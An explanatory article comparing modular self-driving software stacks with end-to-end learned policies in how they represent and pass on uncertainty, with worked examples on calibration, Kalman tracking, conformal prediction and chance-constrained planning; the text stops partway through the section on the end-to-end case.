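# Uncertainty in self-driving and robotic systems: modular stacks and end-to-end policies compared

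## How driving software gets from sensor data to a decision, and where uncertainty enters

Self-driving cars and mobile robots act on an incomplete picture of their surroundings. Cameras lose detail in the dark, distance measurements contain errors, parked vans hide people, and no sensor can measure what a pedestrian intends to do next. The software must still produce steering and braking commands many times a second.

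Engineers build driving software in two main ways. A modular stack has separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes defined outputs to the next. An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned trajectory or a control command. Jointly trained networks fall between the two. Engineers train them as a whole for planning, but they also produce readable outputs such as detected objects and lane lines.

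In a modular stack, whether one module passes its uncertainty on to the next depends on the interface, the set of quantities sent between them. The interface may not include a probability, and if it does, the receiving module may ignore it. An end-to-end policy has no such interfaces, and its designers don't have to make it output a probability at any point.

### One object through a modular stack

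A car is travelling at 50 km/h on an unlit road when something pale appears near the edge of the lane ahead. It could be a plastic bag moving in the wind or a cyclist about to cross. Autoware, an open-source driving software project, publishes the formats in which its modules exchange data, so such an object is fairly easy to follow through a real stack.

Perception comes first and begins with a detector, which produces a list of boxes from camera images and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey of how such systems forecast movement, that each box combines several uncertain estimates: whether something is there, what class it belongs to, and where it is. Detectors then discard the boxes with low scores. According to Autoware's *Perception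 component reference implementation design*, the default lidar detector in version 2.0.0 uses a cut-off of 0.35, and one camera detector uses 0.2. If the pale shape scores 0.3 on lidar, that detector discards it, and no later program receives the score.

Other outputs may still capture it. Autoware also passes on unclassified lidar points that appear to come from obstacles, and a grid map that marks blind spots from which something could emerge. But Autoware's *Perception component design* lists plastic bags, along with smoke and water splashes, among the things the obstacle points should leave out, so the software must still distinguish a bag from a cyclist when it filters those points. Some stacks represent the scene mainly as a grid, with a likelihood of occupancy for each cell. This handles odd shapes better, but as Wang and colleagues note, the grid doesn't show which cells belong to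 the same object or what type of object it is.

Tracking links detections from successive moments into one object with a history, and estimates its speed. Position and speed are uncertain at this stage, and so is whether the shape in this frame is the same object as the shape a tenth of a second ago. ROS's *TrackedObjectKinematics*, a message format from a widely used framework for robot software, attaches a covariance to position, velocity and acceleration. A covariance is a table of how large the errors are and how they vary together. The format also has a flag for objects whose front and back the software cannot tell apart, but no field for the chance that the tracker has joined two different objects. Conventional trackers choose one match, and a mistaken or restarted history leaves the object with a wrong speed. This was one of the failures before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian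 in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Prediction adds uncertainty about what road users intend to do. The program usually outputs a few possible paths for each object, and in ROS's *PredictedPath* each path has a confidence between 0 and 1. The object's class matters a great deal because it determines what kind of movement the program expects. A cyclist at the roadside may wait or cross, for example, while a bag moves with the wind. Yet Wang and colleagues observe that prediction programs typically take only the most likely class from perception. Autoware's default predictor also derives its paths from the lanes of a stored map, so an error in the map can cause an error in the forecast.

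The planner then has to choose a single course of action. Autoware's *Planning*, an older draft of the interface, lists what the planner receives for each object: an existence probability, a probability for each class, position and motion with covariances, and up to ten predicted paths with confidences. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the planner outputs one trajectory, usually ten seconds long in steps of a tenth of a second. The draft's trajectory format has fields for position, speed, acceleration and wheel angle, but none for uncertainty.

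The planner uses fairly blunt rules to turn the detailed list into a single trajectory, and these determine how the car responds to the pale object. Autoware's *Run Out* describes a planning module that slows or stops the car for things moving into its path. By default it considers only objects labelled pedestrian, bicycle or motorcycle. Autoware has no class for plastic bags, and the closest is probably UNKNOWN, which this module ignores by default, though other modules may still stop for it. The module then discards predicted paths below a confidence threshold, and one setting makes it keep only the most confident path. To allow for errors in the remaining predictions, it adds a fixed half-second margin around the predicted moment of collision. It also orders a stop only after predicting a collision continuously for half a second, so that noisy predictions do not cause needless braking.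 At 50 km/h the car covers about seven metres in that time. An earlier package, described in Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise Planner*, keeps one classification per obstacle, and its listed limitations include not responding to an obstacle that object recognition has lost.

Control, the last stage, turns the trajectory into steering and braking. Worn actuators and slippery roads keep the car from moving exactly as commanded, so the controller continuously corrects for this. The controller cannot distinguish a trajectory that brakes for a cyclist who is almost certainly there from one that brakes for a cyclist who is very unlikely to be there.

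A point estimate is a single best guess passed on without its probability or error range. Planning as if that guess were true is called certainty equivalence. In Autoware, some uncertainty information is lost as late as the planner, where label filters and thresholds reduce the probabilities carried in messages to yes or no. A probability field in an interface is therefore weak evidence of uncertainty propagation, which requires later modules to use the probability. Engineers have several methods for doing this, most of which take extra computing time.

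### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, occlusion or chance in the scene, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and is typically high in situations unlike its training data. Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, gives the example of a car trained only in Arizona that then meets snow in Boston or a kangaroo in Australia. The grainy night image of the pale object is a source of aleatoric uncertainty. If the object is a cyclist under a billowing rain cape and the training data contained no such capes, the model also has epistemic uncertainty.

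The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Occlusion counts as aleatoric above because more training data would not let a camera see what is behind a van. But Senanayake's example of epistemic uncertainty is a Mars rover that cannot see some pits because boulders block its view, presumably because the rover could see them from another angle.

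For predicted vehicle positions, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats the two parts as additive:

Σ_total = Σ_aleatoric + Σ_epistemic

Here each Σ is a covariance. A common way to estimate both terms is to train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions. Suppose three networks predict that the object will have moved 0, 1 and 2 metres towards the lane a second from now, and each gives its own prediction a variance of 0.25 square metres. The average of those variances, 0.25, is the aleatoric part. The variance of the three predictions around their mean, about 0.67, is the epistemic part. The total is about 0.92, a standard deviation of just under a metre. Most of it comes from disagreement between the networks, which suggests gaps in the training data more than a poor sensor.

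Any such number is useful only if it means what it appears to mean. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the objects to which a classifier gives a 40% chance of being a cyclist, about 40% should turn out to be cyclists. One standard measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that proved correct:

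ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over the groups, with n_b predictions in group b and N in total. A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If it gives every object the same cyclist probability, equal to the overall share of cyclists, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a cyclist from a bag. Good calibration on one dataset also does not guarantee good calibration on another. A network's raw scores may not behave like probabilities at all, so a detection cut-off of 0.35 need not correspond to a 35% chance that something is there. *UECP* (2026), which studies cars that pool their sensor data, reports that a model's confidence often fails to reflect how reliable the shared evidence is.

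### From separate programs to a single network

The modular stack has been the predominant design since the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government-sponsored race for driverless vehicles. It appeals to teams because they can develop and test each module alone, and can often trace a failure to one of them. But the modules pass only limited information to each other. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) gives the typical case of a detector that outputs a box and a class label but leaves out surrounding context that the planner could have used.

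The modules in a modular stack can be trained networks as well as hand-written code. Many perception modules in Autoware's default stack are already trained networks, and Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes steps for replacing more of the other modules with learned ones. The first step is a learned planner, which Autoware 2.0.0 includes as an option. It still takes tracked objects, a map and traffic-light states as input, so it doesn't receive the information that perception has discarded. In the next step, perception and planning are both learned, with a readable description of the scene passed between them.

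Jointly trained networks go further by using errors in the final plan to adjust the perception part during training. The parts can still pass boxes and lane lines to each other, but many of these networks also share internal features, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning. These features can preserve information about uncertainty that a box would lose. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to connect the parts. UniAD (2023) uses planning to guide the training of perception and prediction. PARA-Drive (2024) runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel from one shared top-down representation of the scene, so planning does not have to wait for or depend on the list of detected objects.

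The single end-to-end policy is at the far end of the range. ALVINN, built in 1989, took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Its modern successors are much larger and usually output a trajectory, but they likewise need no explicit step that labels an object "cyclist". Autoware also plans a hybrid, not included in version 2.0.0, in which a separate safety program uses lidar and radar to check the learned policy's trajectory for obstacles the policy may have missed.

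The line between these categories is less clear in practice. The Autoware project describes the network VAD as a monolithic model that maps six camera images to trajectories. Wang and colleagues list the same network among those that also learn to detect objects, draw the map and forecast other road users' paths. Both descriptions are defensible, and which one fits depends partly on whether anyone reads the intermediate outputs.

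### A bag or a cyclist

A small calculation shows the harm in dropping a probability. Suppose the classifier gives the pale object a 60% chance of being a plastic bag and a 40% chance of being a crossing cyclist. Braking carries a loss of 5 units whatever the object is, which covers delay, discomfort and some risk from the car behind. Driving on carries a loss of 100 if the object is a cyclist and zero if it is a bag.

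| Action | If a bag (60%) | If a cyclist (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drive on | 0 | 100 | 40 |

A planner that receives only the top label, "plastic bag", drives on because driving past a bag carries no penalty. Given the chance that the object is a cyclist, however, the expected penalty for driving on is 40. A planner that receives both probabilities brakes, for a penalty of 5. More generally, if the cyclist's probability is p, the expected penalty for driving on is 100p, so braking is better whenever p exceeds 5%. The top label changes only at 50%, so the label-only planner makes the wrong choice whenever p is between 5% and 50%.

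The example also shows that a calibration error matters when it moves the estimate across the threshold. If the classifier assigns a 40% probability to objects of which 20% are cyclists, the planner still brakes, correctly. But if it assigns 3% to objects of which 10% are cyclists, the planner drives on with an expected loss of 10, when braking would have meant a loss of 5.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) argues that the practical importance of uncertainty in perception depends on whether resolving it would change the plan, and estimates how much resolving it would reduce the planning cost. In this example, identifying the object perfectly would let the car brake only for cyclists, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is 3 units lower than before. Finding out whether a harmless object is a plastic bag or a newspaper would not reduce the cost, because the plan would be the same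 for both.

The basic reason to send the planner a probability as well as a label is that the right threshold for braking depends on information the planner has and the classifier generally does not. Braking is more dangerous with a lorry close behind, and a collision does less harm at walking pace. If these risks were fixed, the classifier could report "possible cyclist" at anything above 5%, and the planner could brake on the label alone.

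An end-to-end policy may reach the same decision without representing the 40% probability anywhere. Suppose its training penalises collisions heavily and braking lightly, and a good share of the pale shapes in its training data were cyclists. Braking then has the lowest average penalty, and the network can learn to brake if it can separate scenes above the 5% threshold from scenes below it. Whether it does depends on the training method. Suppose the network instead learns to copy human drivers, with a penalty on squared error, and those drivers saw clearly enough to brake hard for every cyclist and never for a bag. For images the network cannot tell apart, the output with the lowest expected error is the average of what the drivers did, about 40% of full braking, which may be too little for a cyclist and is unnecessary for a bag.

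### Acting well, and being open to inspection

This raises two practical questions that need different evidence. The first is how well a system acts under uncertainty, for example whether it brakes for the pale object when it should without also braking for every scrap of litter. Driving tests measure this in either open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, so its plans do not affect what happens next. A closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, lets the system's actions change the situation it faces.

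*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) points out that open-loop evaluation returns the car to its recorded position at every step, so the consequences of a bad decision never accumulate. If the recorded driver slowed early for the pale object, the system under test benefits from that caution in every later frame, including from the better view it provided. In a closed-loop test, a system that holds its speed reaches the object sooner, with less time to look and less room to stop. Closed-loop results are therefore more relevant for judging decisions under uncertainty, to the extent that the simulator's sensors and road users behave like real ones.

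The other question is how easily people can oversee and audit the system. Oversight means watching it in operation and being able to intervene in time. An audit examines it outside normal operation, before approval or after a failure, to establish what it does and why. Both depend on the information the system makes available. Autoware's rule-based planner publishes reasons for its current behaviour, such as the position of the obstacle that caused a stop. According to Autoware's own documentation, single-network driving is hard to debug and validate because the scene is represented only in the network's internal features.

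A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. The label-only planner in the example drives on at an expected cost of 40, but if its classifier's output is logged, an investigator can find the discarded 40% probability within minutes. An end-to-end policy might brake correctly for the same object and leave only the camera images and a trajectory that slows down.

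## The case for separate modules that pass their uncertainty on

The main argument for modular stacks that propagate uncertainty is that engineers can access the uncertainty estimates passed between modules. They can compare an estimate with what was actually on the road, correct it if it is overconfident, change it by hand to see how the rest of the software responds, and log it. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such stacks with single networks that detect, track and predict. Those networks may account for class probabilities, but only implicitly, which makes the effect of perception errors hard to analyse or probe.

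Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, defends modular design mainly on grounds of validation. Its account of its safety method says that perception has a ground truth. People will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so engineers can count perception errors on recordings from billions of miles of driving. Driving decisions need a different kind of check because people may disagree on matters such as whether to yield at a junction. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) adds that independent sensors and methods can back each other up, and its *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* describes end-to-end decisions as difficult to interpret, validate or modify. Mobileye is defending its own product, but GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also favours a structured design over pure end-to-end learning, partly for interpretability and safety validation.

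Mobileye's second argument is about rare events. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small artificial network trained on many common examples with ambiguous labels and a few rare ones with clear labels. The number of examples it needs to learn a rare case grows as 1/p², where p is how often the case occurs, so an event ten times rarer needs about a hundred times as much data. This happens because several actions are usually acceptable in ordinary driving but the recording contains only one, and the noise from these arbitrary choices obscures the signal from rare scenes. The companion piece *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) adds that a rare detail may not change what the driver did, in which case a network that only copies driving learns nothing from it.

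They accept that this does not rule out end-to-end learning. One remedy they list is to train the network on extra tasks with their own labels, such as object detection, which is also possible with a jointly trained network. The argument is therefore stronger for training perception on its own labels than for keeping the modules separate.

Mobileye and the researchers also disagree about what the planner should do with uncertainty. Mobileye considers predicting human behaviour unmanageable, and its planner assumes that other road users will do the worst that agreed limits allow. The methods described next keep the probabilities and pass them to later modules.

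### From the tracker to the forecast

Many trackers are versions of the Kalman filter, which maintains a best estimate x of an object's position and speed and a covariance P for the errors in that estimate. Between measurements, the filter moves both forward:

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F is a motion model, for example "keeps its present speed". Q is extra uncertainty for what the model leaves out, such as a cyclist starting to pedal harder. Suppose the tracker knows a cyclist's position to within a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the speed to within 0.5 m/s, and the two errors are independent. After t seconds, the variance of the position is 0.3² + (0.5t)², plus the contribution from Q. Even without Q, the standard deviation grows to 0.58 m after one second and 1.04 m after two. A new position measurement after the first second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, would reduce it from 0.58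 m to 0.27 m.

The tracker has therefore already calculated the uncertainty in its estimates. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021), Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues observed that most forecasting programs nevertheless used only the most likely position and speed, so their forecasts were often overconfident. They set out to fix this problem in Trajectron++, a published forecasting network that takes the tracks of nearby road users and outputs a probability distribution over their future positions.

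The researchers found that feeding the covariance into the network as an additional input did not alone change the spread of the forecasts, and they traced the problem to training. Trajectron++ is trained to maximise the probability it gave to the path each road user took, and for any single recorded path, the best-scoring forecast is a tiny spike centred on it. Averaged over enough outcomes, an accurate spread would score better, but a network that fits its training data closely can still drift towards spikes. The researchers therefore added a second term to the training objective, which penalises the distance between the forecast and a Gaussian (a bell curve, here in two dimensions) centred on the true future position, with the tracker's covariance as its width.

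They tested the new method on simulated particles, on recordings of 1,536 pedestrians, and on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. For most tests, they produced the tracker's uncertainty artificially by running a Kalman filter over the recorded true positions. With these clean tracks, the new method reduced the error in a vehicle's predicted position three seconds ahead from 2.34 m to 2.12 m. For pedestrians, the error rose by at most 0.03 m.

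The more realistic test used a real detector and tracker on nuScenes lidar data. The table gives the forecast error three seconds ahead and the share of true positions that fell within one, two and three standard deviations of the forecast. The shares are calculated from the differences from the ideal that the paper reports.

| Forecast | Error at 3 s | Within 1 SD | Within 2 SD | Within 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
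| Perfectly calibrated Gaussian | – | 39% | 86% | 99% |
| Trajectron++ | 3.66 m | 4% | 15% | 21% |
| New distance term only | 3.13 m | 66% | 87% | 95% |
| Both terms | 3.09 m | 36% | 55% | 67% |

The improvement over Trajectron++ is large, but the full method is still badly overconfident. A region that should contain 99% of true positions contains 67%. The version trained only on the distance term comes much closer to the expected coverage at two and three standard deviations, but its forecasts are too wide near the centre and sometimes veer out of the lane. Perhaps most usefully, anyone could measure this miscalibration, because the method takes in a covariance and outputs a distribution, which can be checked by counting how many true positions fall inside a given region.

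HAICU, the method in the paper by Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, does something similar for an object's class. Trajectron++ has separate network parts for classes such as cars and pedestrians, so it needs each object's class as input. If perception labels a car as a pedestrian, the forecast suddenly spreads out, which can abruptly change the planned path. HAICU uses one shared network for all classes. At every moment it receives the object's position, speed and the probability of each class, and it learns which movements go with which mixture of probabilities.

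At the time, the only public driving dataset with class probabilities was Lyft Level 5, which has 1,118 hours of driving from Palo Alto, and nearly all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore released a second dataset, PUP, with 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo, 11 classes, and the raw output of a classifier from a working self-driving fleet. They compared HAICU with several other methods, including a version of HAICU that received only the most likely class. All the networks were trained to forecast two seconds ahead, but the figures below are for three-second forecasts. Negative log-likelihood penalizes a forecast for giving the true path a low probability, so lower is better.

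| Method | Lyft: error at 3 s | Lyft: negative log-likelihood | PUP: error at 3 s | PUP: negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.05 m | −1.06 | 1.52 m | 0.04 |
| HAICU, top class only | 0.95 m | −1.36 | 1.41 m | −0.23 |
| HAICU, all probabilities | 0.94 m | −1.35 | 1.35 m | −0.35 |

On Lyft the probabilities made no real difference, as expected when nearly all of them are 0 or 1. On PUP, HAICU's error was 0.17 m lower than that of Trajectron++, but 0.11 m of this came from the shared network and only 0.06 m from the probabilities. That 0.06 m is about as large as the statistical uncertainty in the two errors being compared. The evidence is stronger for log-likelihood, where the paper reports a statistically significant improvement from the probabilities. So passing on class probabilities did help, mainly by making the spread of the forecasts more realistic, but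 less than the overall comparison with Trajectron++ suggests. A 2026 study later tested both networks in closed-loop driving.

HAICU also demonstrates "what if" testing. In one scene with a pedestrian and several cars, the researchers overwrote the class probabilities by hand. When they gave every class the same probability, the forecasts became wider. When they labelled everything a pedestrian with certainty, the network predicted that all the objects, including the cars, would move forward at walking speed. The forecasts changed smoothly between such settings. An engineer can use this method to check whether a particular misclassification would have mattered, but it tests only the forecasting network. A planner downstream may react less smoothly because of thresholds.

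### Several futures at once

Both networks output a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(y) = Σ π_k N(y; μ_k, Σ_k)

Each component k represents one possible behaviour, with probability π_k, an expected position μ_k and a covariance Σ_k. The networks allow up to 25 behaviours.

A single Gaussian would be a poor substitute for the mixture. Suppose that two seconds from now a cyclist will either be waiting at the kerb, with a probability of 60%, or be 3 m into the road, with a probability of 40%, and that the position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in either case. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be centred 1.2 m into the road, where the cyclist will almost certainly not be, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. A planner given this Gaussian would avoid a wide stretch of road around an empty spot. The mixture gives the planner two small areas to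 avoid and the probability of each.

### From a forecast to a distance

A planner can use these distributions through a chance constraint, a rule that keeps the probability of a bad event, such as a collision, below a set limit. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* derives one from a Gaussian forecast. Let o be the future centre of another vehicle, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Its distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations, is d, where

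d² = (o − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (o − μ)

In two dimensions, d² is the sum of the squares of two independent standard normal variables. It follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

P(d² ≤ β) = 1 − e^(−β/2)

At the 95% level, β = −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99. Its square root is about 2.45, so the other vehicle's centre lies within about 2.45 standard deviations of its expected position with 95% probability. The region within that distance is an ellipse, or a circle if the uncertainty is equal in all directions.

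To account for the size of the two vehicles, the planner widens the ellipse by their combined half-lengths and half-widths. If the self-driving vehicle keeps its centre outside this larger keep-out region, it cannot collide with the other vehicle anywhere inside the original ellipse, so the chance of avoiding a collision is at least 95%. Uncertainty in the forecast adds 1.2 m of margin when the standard deviation is 0.5 m and 2.4 m when it is 1 m, so better perception leaves the vehicle more room to drive.

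With a mixture, the planner applies the rule to each component. If the chance of no collision is at least 95% in every possible future, it is at least 95% overall. For the cyclist above, the car must stay 0.7 m plus the vehicles' dimensions away from both the kerb position and the position 3 m into the road. The single Gaussian would have required 3.7 m on either side of the empty spot.

A smaller keep-out region would give the same guarantee, although the paper calls this one the smallest that does. The rule treats every position outside the ellipse as a collision, including those on the far side, where the vehicles would not collide. Because rectangular vehicles have no inward curves, all the positions that would cause a collision lie beyond a straight line at least 2.45 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian puts only about 0.7% of its probability there. A margin of 1.64 standard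 deviations, or 0.8 m instead of 1.2 m, would keep the risk from that vehicle at that moment below 5%.

This assumes that the stated covariance is right. In the nuScenes test with a real detector and tracker, only 67% of true positions fell within three standard deviations of the full state-uncertainty method's estimates. A region of 2.45 standard deviations, meant to hold 95% of them, would therefore have held fewer than 67%. A planner that relies on such an understated covariance can satisfy its chance constraint and still take far more risk than the limit allows.

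Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a complete chain of this kind in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their lidar detector estimates aleatoric uncertainty with extra output layers. It estimates epistemic uncertainty by processing each scan several times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. The planner then grows a tree of possible trajectories, checking the probability of a collision as it goes to keep the final plan's risk under a limit. In the driving simulator CARLA, this system outperformed alternatives that ignored perception uncertainty.

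### Sets that do not assume a bell curve

Conformal prediction is an alternative for engineers who distrust the Gaussian. It replaces the assumed shape of the errors with a record of past ones. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, start with any forecasting program and a set of recorded trajectories that it did not train on. They run the program on each recording and note how far the forecast was from the truth. With K recordings and a permitted failure rate of δ, they sort the errors and take the one in position

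⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and a failure rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. Call it C. Then, for a new trajectory,

P(distance between truth and forecast ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

This holds however bad the forecasting program is, but a bad one produces a large C. To prevent collisions, the robot stays at least C plus a fixed clearance from each predicted position.

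The guaranteed 95% probability is an average over the random choice of both the recordings and the new trajectory, so it may not hold for a particular kind of person. If one pedestrian in fifty runs, and the forecast fails for every runner, the 95% can still be correct. The guarantee also requires that the new trajectory come from the same distribution as the recordings and that the robot's movements not change how people behave. Lindemann and colleagues state this last condition and consider it approximately true for a car that drives conservatively.

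Covering a whole trip takes more recordings. To keep the total failure rate over T time steps below δ, the method allows each step only δ/T. With 20 steps and a total of 5%, each step may fail 0.25% of the time, and a finite C then requires at least 399 recordings. With 399, C is the largest error among them. The sets also grow for moments further ahead, because forecasts get worse, and Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that a plan made once at the start may be overcautious or impossible to find. They recommend replanning at each step so that the robot can use fresh, shorter-range forecasts.

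*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that each new robot plan changes how the people around it move, which breaks the guarantee of a fixed prediction set. Its method simulates how people would respond to the plan, recomputes the sets and plans again. The guarantee then depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

Other methods adjust the sets during operation. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested such a method for robot navigation, both in simulation and on a four-legged robot moving among pedestrians. After each step, the software checks whether its earlier forecasts stayed within their bounds. It widens the bounds if they fail too often and tightens them if they fail too rarely. The planner first treats the bounds as a preference rather than a strict rule, so it always finds a plan. A separate check then decides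 whether this plan keeps clear of everyone's bounds. If it does not, the robot tries a short list of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none of these passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified option.

The researchers report a favourable balance of collision avoidance, task success and efficiency compared with the other methods they tested. Their guarantee concerns how often the robot gets closer to people than it should:

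share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r + share of steps with an untracked person or no certified action

The term r shrinks slowly as the robot keeps running, roughly in proportion to 1/ln(T) after T steps, and it also depends on a tuning constant. If that constant is 1, r is still about 0.17 after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten steps a second, so a target of 5% would come with a proven limit of 22%. The robot may well do much better than this limit. But the proof applies to long-run averages, so it gives no limit on the risk to a pedestrian in the next few seconds.

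### Objections and replies

Critics of modular stacks often start by objecting that any interface leaves out information, which is the main argument for a single network. There are also objections to the uncertainty estimates themselves.

Much of this work exists only in research. In 2026, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation* noted that most forecasting programs still ignored uncertainty from perception. Defenders can reply that developers chose to ignore it, and that modular designs could include it with little extra computation. HAICU has only about 117,000 parameters, and the class probabilities add no computational complexity. But the experiment with the covariance input showed that engineers may also have to change how the receiving network learns. Progress also depends on datasets with realistic probabilities, which remain rare. Even nuPlan, the large planning benchmark in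 the 2026 study, has no class probabilities.

A deeper problem is that errors are often related. Mobileye runs one perception system on cameras and another on radar and lidar, and multiplies their probabilities of missing an object. On this basis, Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the data needed for validation at tens of thousands of hours per system, compared with hundreds of millions for a design that merges the sensors early. The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose each misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. Now suppose each system misses 5% of objects in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of driving, and 0.05% the rest of the time. Each still misses about one in 1,000 overall, but both now miss the same object about one time in 40,000, or 25 times as often.

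Engineers can check for this by logging both systems and counting how often they fail together, which they can do only because the systems are separate. A joint failure rate of one in 40,000 would show up fairly soon. But confirming a rate of one in a million directly would take much of the data that multiplying the two failure rates was supposed to make unnecessary. Contracts that set an error rate for each module separately have the same weakness.

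Errors are also correlated over time. A Kalman filter normally treats each measurement error as independent, so its stated uncertainty shrinks as measurements accumulate. If a detector consistently places a cyclist half a metre too far from the lane, after 25 measurements the tracker will report the wrong position with very high confidence. Class errors also persist. In the Lyft data, 2.1% of objects changed their most likely class while the car was observing them, and Ivanovic and colleagues found that a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these cases.

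A module's uncertainty estimates do not cover possibilities that the module leaves out. A covariance describes the error in the position of an object the detector found, but gives no information about objects it missed. Class probabilities add up to 100% over a fixed list, even when the object is not on the list. Epistemic estimates like those of Li and colleagues can help with unfamiliar objects, but only if the detector first proposes a box. CoCoNav's guarantee explicitly counts untracked people as a separate term, but the robot cannot evaluate that term while it is moving because it has no record of the people it failed to detect. An investigator with other recordings could evaluate it afterwards.

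The best reply is probably to have the planner account for what the car cannot see, for example with a map of blind spots. Mobileye's worst-case rules take a similar approach and can require a car to allow for a child behind a parked van without any evidence that one is there. This covers only dangers that somebody thought of in advance. An end-to-end policy has no general solution to this problem either, so the objection is less a reason to reject modular stacks than a reason not to trust their uncertainty estimates too much.

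### When margins add up

The last objection is that a stack that allows for every uncertainty may hardly move. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the areas to avoid become so large that they cover every path. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. The "safest" car would drive slowly enough to stop for a child on a fast electric bike at any point, and would block the traffic behind it.

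This happens quickly. Suppose two pedestrians stand on opposite sides of a street, 7 m apart, and each takes up 0.3 m on the side facing the road. If the forecast for each has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the 95% regions leave a gap of about 4 m. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the gap is 1.5 m, which is too narrow for a car.

The margins widen further because a limit on the risk of the whole plan has to cover every object at every moment. If the total must stay below 5% for five road users over ten time steps, and the planner divides that allowance equally, each check may fail only 0.1% of the time. The multiplier then rises from 2.45 to 3.7 standard deviations. CoCoNav also widens margins in crowds, because it bounds the combined error of everyone in view and applies that bound to each person. If nine people each have a forecast error of 0.3 m, the combined error is 0.9 m, and the robot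 must keep that extra distance from all nine.

Some evidence suggests that such caution is excessive in practice. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation* reports that shrinking HAICU's covariances to a third of their size before passing them to the planner raised the overall driving score from 0.73 to 0.77. The car made more progress along its route, but its average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. The evidence is weak because the change in the score is about the size of its statistical uncertainty. The study attributes the higher score to the original forecasts being too wide. The keep-out region may also contribute, since it is wider than its guarantee requires.

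Passing uncertainty between modules can also reduce the total safety margin, because without it each module tends to add its own. Suppose perception, tracking and prediction each contribute an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If each adds its own 95% margin, the total is 3.7 m. If they pass on their variances and the planner adds a single margin, the combined standard deviation is 0.87 m and the margin is 2.1 m. This saving depends on the errors being independent, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated.

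Planners can also avoid some excess caution by accounting for what they will learn later. The planner in the 2026 study commits only to its first action and keeps a different continuation ready for each way the other vehicles might behave, so it does not need a single path that is safe in every case. CoCoNav's soft preferences similarly keep the robot from getting stuck when no plan satisfies every bound.

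Somebody still has to choose between making progress and avoiding risk. In a modular stack with a chance constraint, they do so by setting a numerical limit. Mobileye wants regulators to define the "reasonable risk" that a car may take, much as they already set speed limits. Regulators could also set a planner's limit, such as 5% or 0.1%, provided that the probabilities the planner uses are well calibrated.

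## The case for one network from sensors to trajectory

A planner that limits collision probability can use only the probabilities that reach it. Developers of end-to-end policies object that much of what the sensors record never reaches the planner. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), said that modular designs have "very leaky abstractions" because one module can hardly pass on every detail to the next, including the uncertainty in the raw measurements.

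One of his examples is a puddle that a car could avoid by using the oncoming lane. A rule against driving through puddles would conflict with a rule against entering the oncoming lane, and the right choice also depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the cameras can see. In another example, small leg movements show whether a group of chickens at the roadside is about to cross. A modular stack would need something like a detector for these movements, plus a field in the interface for its output.

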